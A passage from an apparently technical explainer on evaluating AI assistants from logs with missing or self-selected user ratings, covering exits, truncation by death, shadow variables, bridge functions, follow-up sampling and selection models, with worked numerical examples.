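0.64 + 0.2c

A therefore beats B if c is above 0.30. In reinforcement learning, developers often choose a large negative score to discourage exits.

A fixed score counts the exit as a result of the policy, and it spares the developer from modeling why users leave or what would have happened if they had stayed. If the log shows every exit, the score also fills in the outcomes that exits would leave missing, so the estimate needs no recording weight for them. ICH considers death perhaps the clearest case for a composite outcome, because a treatment that saves lives should get credit for it. *The estimands framework*, a primer on the guideline, gives the example of covid-19 patients who spend fewer days on a ventilator because they die, which looks like a good result unless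 the analyst gives death a poor score.

An assistant's log can have the same problem, because scoring the rest of an abandoned session as zero is also a choice. If each turn a user needs scores −1, a user who would have needed ten turns but gives up after two scores −2 instead of −10, so driving users away improves the average.

The main objection is that the estimate depends on the penalty. Wang and colleagues give −10 and −100 as typical values and point out that the choice can greatly change the estimate. In the example, A's value is −1.36 with a penalty of −10 and −19.36 with a penalty of −100. At −10, one more exit per hundred users lowers the value as much as ten fewer successes. Few developers could defend that ratio, and nothing in the log supports it. Medicine has no standard figure either. *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* notes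 that few quality-of-life questionnaires define a score for death.

Ranking outcomes avoids the need to choose a number. Van Eijk, Roes and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Loss and Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, describe how some researchers rank every patient who died below every survivor in trials for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys muscle control. If leaving ranks below failing, a random user of B does better than a random user of A 31% of the time, worse 19% of the time, and the same 50% of the time. The developer still has to decide that leaving is worse than failing, and the result no longer shows how many users succeeded. Van Eijk and colleagues also warn that either part of a combined outcome can drive the result, which makes it harder to interpret.

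Simplicity may be a weak reason to choose a penalty. In *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes*, Bahti, Kahan and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of trial experts, patients and relatives what matters in a method for handling deaths in critical-care trials. The panel agreed that accuracy, ease of interpretation, clinical relevance and relevance to patients were critical. "Statistical simplicity", meaning few assumptions, did not reach the threshold, and 11 of 29 panellists ranked it least important. The panel wasn't comparing particular methods, so this doesn't count directly against penalties. A developer who uses a penalty can at least report the break-even score, here 0.30, and the exit rate alongside the value.

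### The outcome while people remain

The while-on-treatment strategy works best when every turn has an outcome, because users who leave still contribute their earlier turns. The developer must then choose between averaging over users and averaging over turns. Suppose one user succeeds in eight of ten turns and another leaves after two failed turns. The success rate is 0.40 averaged over users but 0.67 averaged over turns, because the user who left contributes fewer turns. An assistant can therefore raise its success rate per turn by driving dissatisfied users away sooner.

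In the two-assistant example, the only outcome comes at the end, so users who leave early contribute no outcome. The 0.80 for A describes only the 800 users who chose to stay, while the 0.70 for B describes all of B's users. ICH warns against comparing such groups because the people in them may differ.

Van Eijk and colleagues show the danger in a simulated trial of a drug that has no effect on ALS patients' daily functioning but doubles their risk of death. After a year, 85% of patients on placebo are alive, compared with 75% on the drug.

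| Method | Apparent effect on functioning, in points |
|---|---|
| Survivors only | +0.84 |
| Deceased patients get the worst score among survivors | −1.81 |
| Rate of decline while alive, from a model of all patients | +0.07 |

The drug appears to help survivors because patients who decline faster are more likely to die, and more of them die on the drug. Comparing rates of decline while patients are alive gives an estimate close to the drug's true effect on decline, which is zero, but that estimate alone would not show that the drug kills people. ICH therefore recommends reporting the timing of such events alongside any estimate of this kind.

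Researchers don't agree on what to estimate. Van Eijk and colleagues classify 14 ALS trials published from 2018 to 2021. Six used a hypothetical strategy, five a while-alive strategy and three a composite strategy. They consider the hypothetical strategy reasonable when few patients die, but least informative when more than 20% to 30% do.

### When no outcome exists after the exit

Analysts who use a recording weight assume that the missing outcome has a value. A patient who has died has no quality of life to measure, a problem statisticians call *truncation by death*. The same problem can arise without a death, as when a study measures customers' satisfaction with their third month of a service and some cancelled after the first.

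*Multiply Robust Off-policy Evaluation and Learning under Truncation by Death* (Chu, Yang and Lu, 2023) extends off-policy evaluation to this case. One of its examples uses records of 798 severely ill sepsis patients, with an organ-failure score at 48 hours as the outcome. By then 240 patients had died, and another 185 were alive but had no recorded score. A recording weight makes sense for the 185, whose organ function could have been scored, but not for the 240, who had no score to record because they had died.

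Chu and colleagues address this with *principal stratification*, which groups people by what would happen to them under each action. In the two-assistant example, 80% of users would stay with either assistant and 20% would stay only with B. Only the first group, the *always-survivors*, has an outcome under both assistants, so Chu and colleagues define the policy value as the average outcome in that group.

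Nobody can identify this group directly, because the log doesn't show whether a user who stayed with B would also have stayed with A. Chu and colleagues make two main assumptions to estimate the group's average outcome. *Monotonicity* means that one of the two actions never drives away a user whom the other would keep. *Principal ignorability* means that, among users in the same context who stay under that action, those who would also have stayed under the other action have the same average outcome as those who wouldn't.

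Let s(X,A) be the chance that a user stays after the logged action, and s_min(X) the chance under the action that keeps fewer users. The value is then

V_stay(π) = E[ (π/π0) · (O/e) · (s_min(X)/s(X,A)) · R ] / E[ s_min(X) ]

Here e is the chance that the log records an outcome that exists. The extra factor makes the mix of contexts match that of the always-survivors. If context plays no role, the factor changes nothing in the example, and the values for the always-survivors are 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B.

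In simulations with 2,000 patients, the typical error of this kind of estimator was about 0.11, compared with 0.66 for standard weighting and 0.51 for a standard doubly robust estimator. The comparison favored the new estimator, because the simulated data satisfied both assumptions and the standard methods average over a different mix of patients. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that principal ignorability may be hard to justify in practice. It is doubtful for an assistant, because the users who would leave A may well have harder tasks or less patience.

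Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, drop principal ignorability and calculate bounds instead. B succeeds with 70% of all users. If those successes include everyone who would have left A, B's rate among the always-survivors is (0.70 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.625. If they include none of those users, the rate is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. A's rate of 0.80 lies between these bounds, so we can't tell from the data which assistant is better for this group.

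Even a precise answer would leave out the users whom A drives away. Huang and Jiang therefore also estimate survival rates and look for policies that do well for always-survivors while keeping overall survival at least as high as under an existing policy. If B is already in use, this requirement rules out A, however well A serves the users who stay.

Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, extend the approach to several decisions and say that analysts often misapply weights designed for censoring to patients who have died. Two yes-or-no decisions give four treatment sequences, and patients fall into sixteen groups according to which sequences they would survive. Always-survivors would survive all four. Ten such decisions give 1,024 sequences, including some made up entirely of bad answers, and few users of an assistant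 would stay through every one. For long conversations, the value would therefore describe only a small group of unusually patient users.

### Leaving because the task is done

Users can also leave because they found what they wanted. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, studied abandoned Google searches, in which the user neither clicked a result nor searched again within 24 hours. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave satisfied, which the researchers call *good abandonment*. Search companies generally treated abandoned searches as a sign of failure.

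Li and colleagues took 3,600 abandoned searches from the United States, Japan and China and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need without a click. The share ranged from 19% for computers in Japan to 55% for phones in the United States. These figures are upper limits because they assume an ideal page. For the searches that such a page could have satisfied, Google's actual results clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of cases on computers and 70% on phones. The researchers inferred the needs from the searches and didn't ask the users.

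If satisfied exits score 1 and other exits score 0, assistant A beats B when more than 30% of A's leavers are satisfied. A satisfied leaver has an outcome that the log doesn't record, so that exit is missing data and a recording weight is appropriate. But a frustrated exit may look the same in the log. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016) note in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* that good abandonment is a challenge for most measures of search satisfaction, because these usually rely on clicks and time spent on pages.

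Some companies count it as a success when a customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom, which sells AI customer support, calls this a "soft" resolution in its help page *Autonomous Resolution*. A "hard" resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved. *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post by an Intercom customer, bosbeest, objects to this kind of assumption and asks why staff would write to someone in the same chat if the problem were already solved. Intercom confirmed in reply that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. If all 200 of assistant A's leavers had received some answer first, this rule would give A a success rate of 0.84, whether or not the answers helped.

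## Recovering unrecorded outcomes from a related variable

The log with 700 recorded successes, 900 recorded failures and 8,400 blanks is compatible with any success rate from 0.07 to 0.91. But a developer usually has information about a session besides the user's mark. For example, the log may record whether each user came back the next day, including users who left no mark. If satisfied users return more often, the number of returning users gives information about the missing marks. Under two conditions, that information is enough to find the success rate.

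### Shadow variables

A *shadow variable*, Z, is a variable that the log contains for every session and that satisfies

Z ⟂ O | X, A, R (exclusion)

not (Z ⟂ R | X, A, O = 1) (relevance)

Exclusion means that among sessions with the same context, action and outcome, Z is unrelated to whether the outcome is recorded. Returning and leaving a mark may still be correlated across all sessions, but only because both depend on success. Relevance means that among recorded sessions with the same context and action, Z is related to the outcome. A developer can check relevance in the log, but exclusion is much harder to check because it also concerns sessions whose outcomes are missing.

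*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (2015) develops this strategy. Some statisticians call the variable a "nonresponse instrument", although it is nearly the reverse of an ordinary instrument, which affects whether the outcome is recorded but not the outcome itself.

Wang and colleagues give an example from a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, in which many teachers' assessments were missing. A teacher's willingness to fill in the form might depend on what the teacher thought of the child but, given that opinion, is unlikely to depend on what a parent wrote on a separate form. Parents' and teachers' opinions also tend to agree, so the parent's report is a plausible shadow variable. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024), the missing variable is how much patients drink,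 and the shadow variable is alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease caused by long-term drinking.

### Solving for the recording probabilities

Suppose 80% of users return the next day after a success and 30% after a failure. The log then looks like this:

| | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User returned | 560 | 270 | 6,500 |
| User did not return | 140 | 630 | 3,500 |
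| Total | 700 | 900 | 10,000 |

Let e1 be the recording probability for successes and e0 the one for failures. By exclusion, these are the same whether or not the user returned. Each recorded success therefore stands for 1/e1 successes and each recorded failure for 1/e0 failures, and the weighted totals must match the last column:

560/e1 + 270/e0 = 6,500

140/e1 + 630/e0 = 3,500

The solution is e1 = 0.1 and e0 = 0.3. The 700 recorded successes then represent 7,000, and the estimated success rate is 0.70, which is correct.

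Splitting the sessions by a logged variable didn't help earlier, but it does here because under exclusion the groups have the same recording probabilities. The second group adds only one unknown, its success rate, so there are now four known numbers and four unknowns.

The developer could also have treated returning as an ordinary feature in the recording model. Users who returned left a mark in 12.8% of sessions and the others in 22%, and weighting by the inverse of these rates gives a success rate of 0.50. This analysis assumes that recording depends on returning and not on the outcome, while the shadow-variable analysis assumes the opposite. Both fit the log equally well, so the log can't be used to choose between them, even though their estimates differ by 20 percentage points.

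Wang and colleagues use a general form of these equations to estimate the weights for their multi-step estimator. In the notation for single decisions, it is

E[ (O / e(X,A,R;ψ) − 1) · h(X,A,Z) ] = 0

ψ stands for the unknown parameters of the recording model, and h is a list of functions that the analyst chooses, one for each parameter. The equation holds because, by exclusion, the mean of O given X, A, R and Z is e(X,A,R), so the term in brackets has a mean of zero. A session with no recorded outcome contributes −h, which the analyst can calculate without knowing R. In the example, h consists of one function that is 1 for users who returned and another that is 1 for those who didn't.

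The parametric version assumes a complete formula for the recording probability, such as a logistic regression that includes the outcome, and solves for its coefficients. Wang and colleagues advise keeping h simple, for instance by using a constant, the other variables untransformed, and the shadow variable. The semiparametric version uses the exponential tilt from the sensitivity analysis, with its flexible dependence on the logged variables. The analyst divides the shadow variable into L levels, which gives L equations. One determines the flexible part, and the other L − 1 determine the tilt. In a sensitivity analysis the developer has to choose the tilt, but here it can be estimated from the log, provided that exclusion holds. In the example the estimate is 1.35, the true value.

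For the intensive-care records, Wang and colleagues model early discharge as depending on the patient's current coma score, which measures consciousness and is missing if the patient has left. Their shadow variable is the coma score from the previous four-hour step. They argue that the earlier score helps to predict the patient's current health but adds nothing about discharge once current health is known. This is reasonable but open to doubt, because a doctor might keep a patient who has only just become alert for longer than one who has been alert all day, and then the earlier score would affect discharge directly. The test with artificial dropout can't settle the question, because its deletion rule ignored the earlier score, which made the exclusion assumption true by design.

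### Scores instead of weights

Wei and colleagues avoid recording weights by using a *bridge function*, b, which gives each value of Z a score whose average equals the outcome:

E[ b(X,A,Z) | X, A, R ] = R

In the example, the score is 1.4 if the user returned and −0.6 if not. The average score is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 after a success and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 after a failure. Because the score is right on average in both cases, it is right on average for any mixture of successes and failures. It is still a poor guess at a single session's outcome, which is either 1 or 0. Across all sessions, the average score is 0.65 × 1.4 − 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.70.

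The developer can work out these scores from the recorded sessions alone, because exclusion implies that unrecorded successes and failures have the same return rates as recorded ones. The developer can also keep the recorded outcomes and score only the unrecorded ones. Of the 8,400 users who left no mark, 5,670 returned and 2,730 did not, so their scores add up to 6,300. Adding the 700 recorded successes gives an estimated total of 7,000 successes. To evaluate a different target policy, the developer still multiplies by the policy weight, since a bridge function replaces only the recording weight.

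When the outcome and the shadow variable each have two values, scores and recording weights give the same estimate. Let q1 and q0 be the return rates after recorded successes and failures. Both methods reduce to

success rate = (overall return rate − q0) / (q1 − q0)

which is (0.65 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70. They can differ when outcomes have many levels. Weighting then usually requires a model of how recording depends on the outcome, while a bridge function requires a model of the scores.

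### Weak shadow variables

When success barely affects whether users return, the denominator in that formula is small and the scores become much noisier. If the return rates are 55% and 45%, the scores become 5.5 and −4.5, which still average to 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. With 10,000 sessions, the standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.13, so a 95% confidence interval around 0.70 would run from about 0.44 to 0.96. The developer would need about 36 times as many sessions to recover the original precision.

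In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) studies this problem by varying ρ, the correlation between the shadow variable and a part of the outcome that the other variables don't explain. For a method closely related to bridge functions, the standard deviation of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/ρ. The table shows the median error in some of the simulations. The last column shows the error with an added penalty that stabilises the calculation.

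| ρ | Log size | Complete cases | Recording weights | Bridge-type method | Bridge-type, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 0.497 | 0.423 | 0.733 | 0.464 |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.271 |
| 0.20 | 8,000 | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| 0.50 | 8,000 | 0.499 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With a weak shadow variable and a small log, the unpenalised bridge-type method does worse than ignoring the missing outcomes. Recording weights do a little better, but in that setting their calculation failed to produce an answer in about a quarter of runs. Once ρ reaches 0.20, the choice of method makes little difference, so a developer gains more from finding a stronger shadow variable than from choosing between weights and scores.

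Ordinary confidence intervals may not show that a shadow variable is weak. At ρ = 0.05, Bücker found that nominal 95% intervals for how strongly recording depends on the outcome contained the true value only 90% to 92% of the time. Intervals designed for weak shadow variables reached 95%, but fewer than 7% of them were bounded at both ends, so the data usually could not rule out arbitrarily strong dependence in at least one direction.

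### Outcomes with more than two values

If the outcome is a star rating, relevance is not enough, because the shadow variable has to distinguish every rating from the others. The required condition is *completeness*, which means that for any function g, if E[ g(R) | X, A, Z, O = 1 ] is zero for every value of Z, then g(R) must be zero. If completeness fails, different recording probabilities can fit the log equally well.

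When R and Z each have a finite number of values, completeness is a condition on the table of recorded counts for one context and action, with a row for each value of Z and a column for each value of R. The table's rank must equal the number of outcome values, so no column can be a weighted sum of the others. In the example, the columns are (560, 140) and (270, 630), which are not proportional, so the two equations have a single solution. If users returned equally often after successes and failures, the columns would be proportional and the equations would not determine e1 and e0 separately.

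A table with two rows has a rank of at most two, so next-day return can recover a success rate but not the full distribution of one-to-five-star ratings. *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015) likewise notes that a binary shadow variable is enough for a binary outcome. For a continuous outcome, at least one shadow variable must be continuous, and further conditions must also hold.

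A shadow variable that fails this condition can still narrow the worst-case bounds a great deal. Suppose users would give one star to 2,000 of 10,000 sessions, two stars to 3,000 and three stars to 5,000, an average of 2.30. They actually rate 30% of the one-star sessions and 10% of the others, so the average recorded rating is 1.93. The worst-case bounds on the full average are 1.13 and 2.85. Now suppose 20%, 30% and 80% of users return after one-, two- and three-star sessions. Many combinations of unrecorded ratings would produce the observed total of 5,300 returning users, but all of them put the full average between 2.12 and 2.41, a range that excludes the recorded average.

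Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, calculate such bounds by linear programming. They propose using a language model to produce a *weak shadow variable*, which satisfies exclusion but may not be complete. If a customer leaves no rating, the transcript is usually still available, and a language model can use it to score how well the customer's problem was solved. In partly simulated tests on real customer-service dialogues, these scores made the bounds about 89% narrower. The midpoints of the bounds had about 41% less error than estimates from standard methods for outcomes missing not at random.

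The model's scores can be noisy or two stars too generous, as long as their errors are unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. This is a much weaker requirement than being accurate enough to replace the missing ratings. It helps that the same model scores every transcript, whether or not there is a rating. But a transcript also shows how talkative or irritable the customer is, and those traits may affect who leaves a rating. So Chen and colleagues recommend prompts about the quality of the service, such as whether the answer was correct, and advise against including the customer's history or demographics. Those details may make the score a less suitable shadow variable even if they help it predict the rating.

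### The next state as a shadow variable

For long interactions, Wei and colleagues use the next state as the shadow variable, so the developer doesn't have to find a separate one. For the patient who skips a questionnaire, the next state would be the next set of lab results. Exclusion then means that, given the current state, action and outcome, whether the log contains the outcome is unrelated to the next state.

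The method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits a bridge function to the recorded outcomes, replaces each missing outcome with the function's output, and uses the result to estimate Q from the Bellman equation. To fit the bridge function, the method uses a second function to find combinations of state, action and outcome for which the outputs are wrong on average, then adjusts the bridge function to remove those errors. The target policy may also depend on whether an outcome is missing, as when a doctor treats a patient more cautiously because the last test result is missing.

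The method needs the next state, so it can handle missing outcomes but not early exits, which leave both the outcome and the next state unrecorded. For exits, the developer needs a shadow variable recorded before the exit, like the earlier coma score, or outside the session, like next-day return.

Wei and colleagues tested the bridge method in simulations with 20%, 40% and 80% of outcomes missing, repeating each setting with 50 random seeds. Good outcomes were more likely to be recorded. In eight-step interactions, the method had the lowest mean squared error at every log size from 64 to 2,048 trajectories, and its error kept falling as the log grew. Its advantage was much smaller when the outcome was a nearly linear function of the states, and with 80% of those outcomes missing, ordinary regression imputation did about as well.

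They also used hospital records of 13,943 sepsis patients over ten four-hour steps. The log contained every outcome, so they deleted some and compared each estimate with the one from the full data.

| Outcomes deleted | Full data | Bridge function | Recording weights | Recorded steps only | Regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
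| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

(The full-data value changes from row to row because the target policy lowers doses after a missing outcome, so more deletions mean different treatment.)

The bridge method was the most accurate in every row, and with 20% deleted it was nearly exact. With 80% deleted, its estimate was more than twice the full-data value, so Wei and colleagues are too generous in describing it as close to that value even under severe missingness. A developer without the full data would have had no warning of this error, because the reported standard error was only 0.03.

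The test was also easy because the outcome at each step is the fall in the patient's organ-failure score, which is part of the state. An analyst could recover every missing outcome exactly by subtracting the next score from the current one. Since a perfect bridge function exists, the errors in the table must come from fitting it. One likely reason is that bad outcomes were rarely recorded, so the neural network had few to learn from. In most applications, the next state contains much less information about the outcome, so errors could be larger.

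The comparison with recording weights is not entirely fair either, because some of the weighted method's error does not come from weighting. Besides using a predicted outcome in its recording model, the method learns only from steps with a recorded outcome. It therefore evaluates the target policy as if the previous outcome were always available, although the policy acts differently when it isn't.

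For an AI assistant, the user's next message could serve as the shadow variable for a missing rating of the last answer. This would fail if rating an answer changed what happened next. For example, if a thumbs-down prompts the assistant to try again, the next message depends on whether the user left a rating, even among equally dissatisfied users.

### When mood affects both

The same problem can arise without any direct effect. Users in a good mood may be more likely both to leave a mark and to return, whether or not the session succeeded. Suppose half of users are in a good mood, which makes them three times as likely as the others to leave a mark and 20 percentage points more likely to return. Overall, users still mark 10% of successes and 30% of failures, and still return after 80% of successes and 30% of failures. But three quarters of the marks now come from users in a good mood, so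 the return rates in *recorded* sessions are 85% and 35%. The estimate becomes

(0.65 − 0.35) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.60

instead of 0.70. Nothing in the log looks wrong, since the implied recording probabilities of about 12% and 23% are perfectly believable.

If return rates in recorded sessions are too high by the same amount after successes and failures, the bias is minus that amount divided by q1 − q0. A shift of 5 points therefore lowers the estimate by 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 here. With the weaker return rates of 55% and 45%, the same shift would lower it by 0.05/0.10 = 0.50, to 0.20, which is much worse than the complete-case rate of 0.44. A weak shadow variable therefore makes the estimate both imprecise and very sensitive to small violations of exclusion.

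The formula also gives a tipping point. When the developer observes return rates of 80% and 30% and claims a success rate above 0.60, the claim fails if users who leave marks are at least 5 percentage points less likely to return than all users with the same outcome. The plausibility of such a gap may be easier to judge than the recording probabilities. Chen and colleagues offer a more general version, which limits how much the odds of a missing outcome can vary with the shadow variable and recalculates the bounds for each limit.

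If the log contains a good measure of mood, the developer can add it to the context, X, and solve the equations separately for each mood. The number of ratings a user left in earlier sessions might partly stand in for mood, since it reflects a general willingness to leave marks.

### Judging a proposed shadow variable

Whether a logged variable predicts recording is a poor test of exclusion. If recording depends on the outcome and the shadow variable is related to the outcome, the shadow variable should predict recording when the outcome is left out of the model. In the original example, users who returned left marks in 12.8% of sessions and the others in 22%, although exclusion held exactly. Bücker found the same pattern in simulations, where valid shadow variables that predicted the outcome better seemed to violate exclusion more.

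Searching this way also tends to select irrelevant variables. Bücker reanalysed a study he had co-authored of 9,780 loan applications to a German bank. Repayment was known only for the 4,000 applicants the bank accepted. The original study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable because this was the weakest predictor of acceptance. But it was also useless for predicting default, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The original study estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same application details. Bücker's reanalysis gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not guarantee the coverage of even that range.

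*A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* (2019) describes a more careful choice of shadow variable in a study of children's mental health. The researchers fitted a model for outcomes missing not at random and found that whether an outcome was recorded did not depend on whether a father figure lived in the household. They then used that variable as the shadow variable. The fitted model gives better evidence than a lack of correlation, but the evidence is only as reliable as the model's assumed form.

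The process that determines which outcomes are recorded can rule out whole groups of variables as shadow variables. None of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics was usable, nor were any of the six that Bücker examined in 1.8 million applications to the lender Lending Club. He explains that a lender trying to predict default will use every characteristic that helps, so any useful predictor also affects who gets a loan. A developer who sends sessions to human graders whenever a model predicts failure would have the same problem with the variables in that model. But the developer could record the selection probabilities and wouldn't need a shadow variable.

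The log can contain evidence against exclusion. In the main example, the overall return rate must lie between the rates for recorded failures and recorded successes. If 85% of all users returned, no success rate could explain it, and sampling error aside, the developer would have to reject next-day return as a shadow variable. The same would be true if the estimated recording probability were above 1. When a shadow variable has more values than the outcome, there are more equations than unknowns, and the equations may contradict each other. If two shadow variables give clearly different success rates, at least one is invalid. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are valid, because mood could bias both in the same way, as could easily happen with next-day return and the tone of the user's last message.

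The developer can get better evidence by changing how often users leave marks. Suppose a random half of users see a rating prompt, which leads more of them to leave marks but doesn't itself affect success or returning. If exclusion holds, the return rate after recorded successes should be about 80% with or without the prompt. If it is 85% without the prompt and 81% with it, the users who rate without prompting are probably unusual in some way that also affects whether they return. A stable rate would support exclusion but not prove it, since the prompt may only persuade more users of the same kind to leave marks.

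## Collecting a random sample of the missing outcomes

A shadow variable gives the right answer only if exclusion holds, and a developer can't prove that from the log. The developer doesn't need that assumption if they can still find out how some of the unrecorded sessions ended and they choose those sessions at random. The recording probabilities for those sessions are then known, and it no longer matters why users left no record of the outcome.

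### Following up the silent sessions

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this method in 1946 for surveys that begin with a cheap mailed questionnaire. Interviewers then visit a random sample of the people who didn't reply. The method is still in use. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes how a major American survey applied it.

Take the log with 700 recorded successes, 900 recorded failures and 8,400 blanks. Suppose the developer draws 400 of the blanks at random and establishes how every one of those sessions ended, perhaps by contacting the users. If 300 succeeded, each drawn session stands for 21 unrecorded ones, and the estimated success rate is

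(700 + 21 × 300) / 10,000 = 0.70

The standard error is about 0.018, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.66 to 0.74. The 1,600 volunteered marks alone gave an estimate of 0.44. Following up only 100 sessions, with the same success rate, would have given an interval from 0.63 to 0.77, which is enough to show that the assistant's value is above 0.60.

To evaluate a target policy, let O be 1 if the user left a mark, F be 1 if the developer drew the session for follow-up, and p be the probability of drawing it. The estimator is

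V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [π/π0] · [ O_i + (1 − O_i) · F_i/p_i ] · R_i

The draw depends only on the lottery, so the second bracket has a mean of 1 for every session, whatever its outcome. The estimate is therefore exactly unbiased if the policy weights are correct. The developer can also vary p, for example by drawing more of the sessions with large policy weights.

Some follow-ups will fail. Suppose 100 of the 400 sessions stay unresolved and 225 of the other 300 succeeded. Treating the 100 first as failures and then as successes gives worst-case bounds of 0.54 and 0.75. The gap between them is 0.84 × 0.25 = 0.21, the share of sessions without a mark times the share of follow-ups that failed. We can no longer tell from these bounds alone whether the assistant beats 0.60. It does if at least 28 of the 100 unresolved sessions succeeded, which is a much lower success rate than the 75% among the resolved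 ones.

Resolving a larger share of the sampled sessions would narrow these bounds, but drawing more sessions wouldn't. If the developer drew 200 sessions and resolved 190, the bounds would be 0.04 wide and the standard error would rise only to about 0.026. It is therefore usually better to draw fewer sessions and put more effort into resolving each one.

*Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017) develops the theory for randomised experiments and applies it to a real one. Each of the 1,980 subjects read one of two articles about American politics. Ten days later, the researchers asked them how far apart typical Democrats and Republicans are, on a scale from 0 to 6, and 536 didn't answer. The worst-case bounds on the difference between the articles' effects ran from −1.54 to 1.71.

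The researchers then drew 50 silent subjects from each group and offered them $4 instead of the original $1. Of these 100 people, 72 answered, and the bounds narrowed to −0.34 and 0.57. These bounds still don't show which article had the larger effect. The estimated effect among the subjects who answered at first was 0.126, just significant at the 10% level. In a sensitivity analysis, that significance disappeared once about 7% of the outcomes still missing after the follow-up were assumed to take extreme values.

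The method adds one assumption, which Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*. The follow-up must yield the same outcome that the original request would have yielded. This assumption can fail if people answer differently on the phone, if too much time passes, or if payment changes their answers, as Airbnb's coupon may have done.

A user who was happy with an assistant's code on Monday may have found a bug by Friday. The later opinion may be more useful, but the estimate would then mix marks left at the time with opinions collected later. The developer can check whether opinions changed by also contacting a random sample of the users who did leave marks and comparing each user's new answer with the original mark.

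### Randomised requests for a rating

Developers often cannot contact users afterwards. They can instead ask a random half of users for a rating, or offer them a reward for one. This changes the chance that the outcome is recorded and ideally leaves the outcome itself unchanged.

Such a request is an instrument, so it must affect whether the outcome is recorded but be unrelated to success. These conditions are nearly the reverse of those for a shadow variable. Randomising the request largely ensures that it is unrelated to success, but the request must also not change the outcome itself, so it should appear after the session has ended and use neutral wording.

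Suppose the 10,000 sessions split evenly, and the log looks like this:

| | Sessions | Recorded successes | Recorded failures | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 5,000 | 350 | 450 | 0.44 |
| Request | 5,000 | 980 | 660 | 0.60 |

By the same reasoning as with Airbnb's coupon, the 16-point gap shows that recording depends on the outcome in at least one group. But this test can miss such dependence. If the request had doubled the recording rates of both successes and failures, both groups would have shown the same wrong value, 0.44.

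The request alone doesn't reveal the true rate. The log gives four numbers, the recorded successes and failures in each group. There are five unknowns: the success rate and two recording probabilities per group. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, make the same point in general and show which further restrictions are enough. Each row of this table adds a different assumption to the same log:

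| Extra assumption | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 to 0.87 |
| The request reduces the chance of leaving no mark by the same proportion for everyone | 0.70 |
| The request multiplies the odds of a mark equally after successes and failures | 0.84 |
| Success and willingness to rate follow a joint bell curve | 0.84 |

The first point estimate comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*. Under their assumption, the success rate among unrecorded sessions is the increase in recorded successes divided by the increase in all marks:

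(980 − 350) / (1,640 − 800) = 0.75

The two groups have 7,560 unrecorded sessions. Adding 75% of them to the 1,330 recorded successes gives 7,000 successes, or a rate of 0.70. In the simplest case, where the request never discourages anyone from rating, the assumption means that satisfied and dissatisfied silent users are equally likely to respond when asked. The extra raters are a random sample of the silent users, like one drawn by a follow-up lottery, only if this assumption holds.

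Zhang and colleagues apply the method to a household survey in Botswana, where many people didn't take an HIV test. The researchers assigned interviewers at random, and an interviewer's experience affects whether people agree to be tested but not whether they have HIV. The interviewer's effect on agreement may well be independent of a person's reasons for refusing, but the data can't confirm this.

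The estimate of 0.84 assumes equal odds, a restriction that Sun and colleagues show is sufficient. This assumption sounds as harmless as equal proportions. The 14-point gap between the two estimates comes entirely from their different assumptions about how the request affects satisfied and dissatisfied users.

### Selection models

The last row of the table uses a *selection model*, an approach best known from the economist James Heckman. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats selection as a variable missing from a regression and estimates that variable in a first step. In the model, a user leaves a mark when a hidden willingness passes a threshold. If willingness and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution, the mean recorded outcome is

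E[ R | X, A, O = 1 ] = r(X,A) + κ · M(e)

where M(e) is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with a share e of its area to the left, divided by e. The number κ is positive if willing raters tend to have better outcomes and negative if they have worse ones. The analyst first estimates the recording probability e with and without the request, then finds r and κ by regressing the recorded outcomes on M(e). When everyone leaves a mark, M(e) is zero and the bias disappears.

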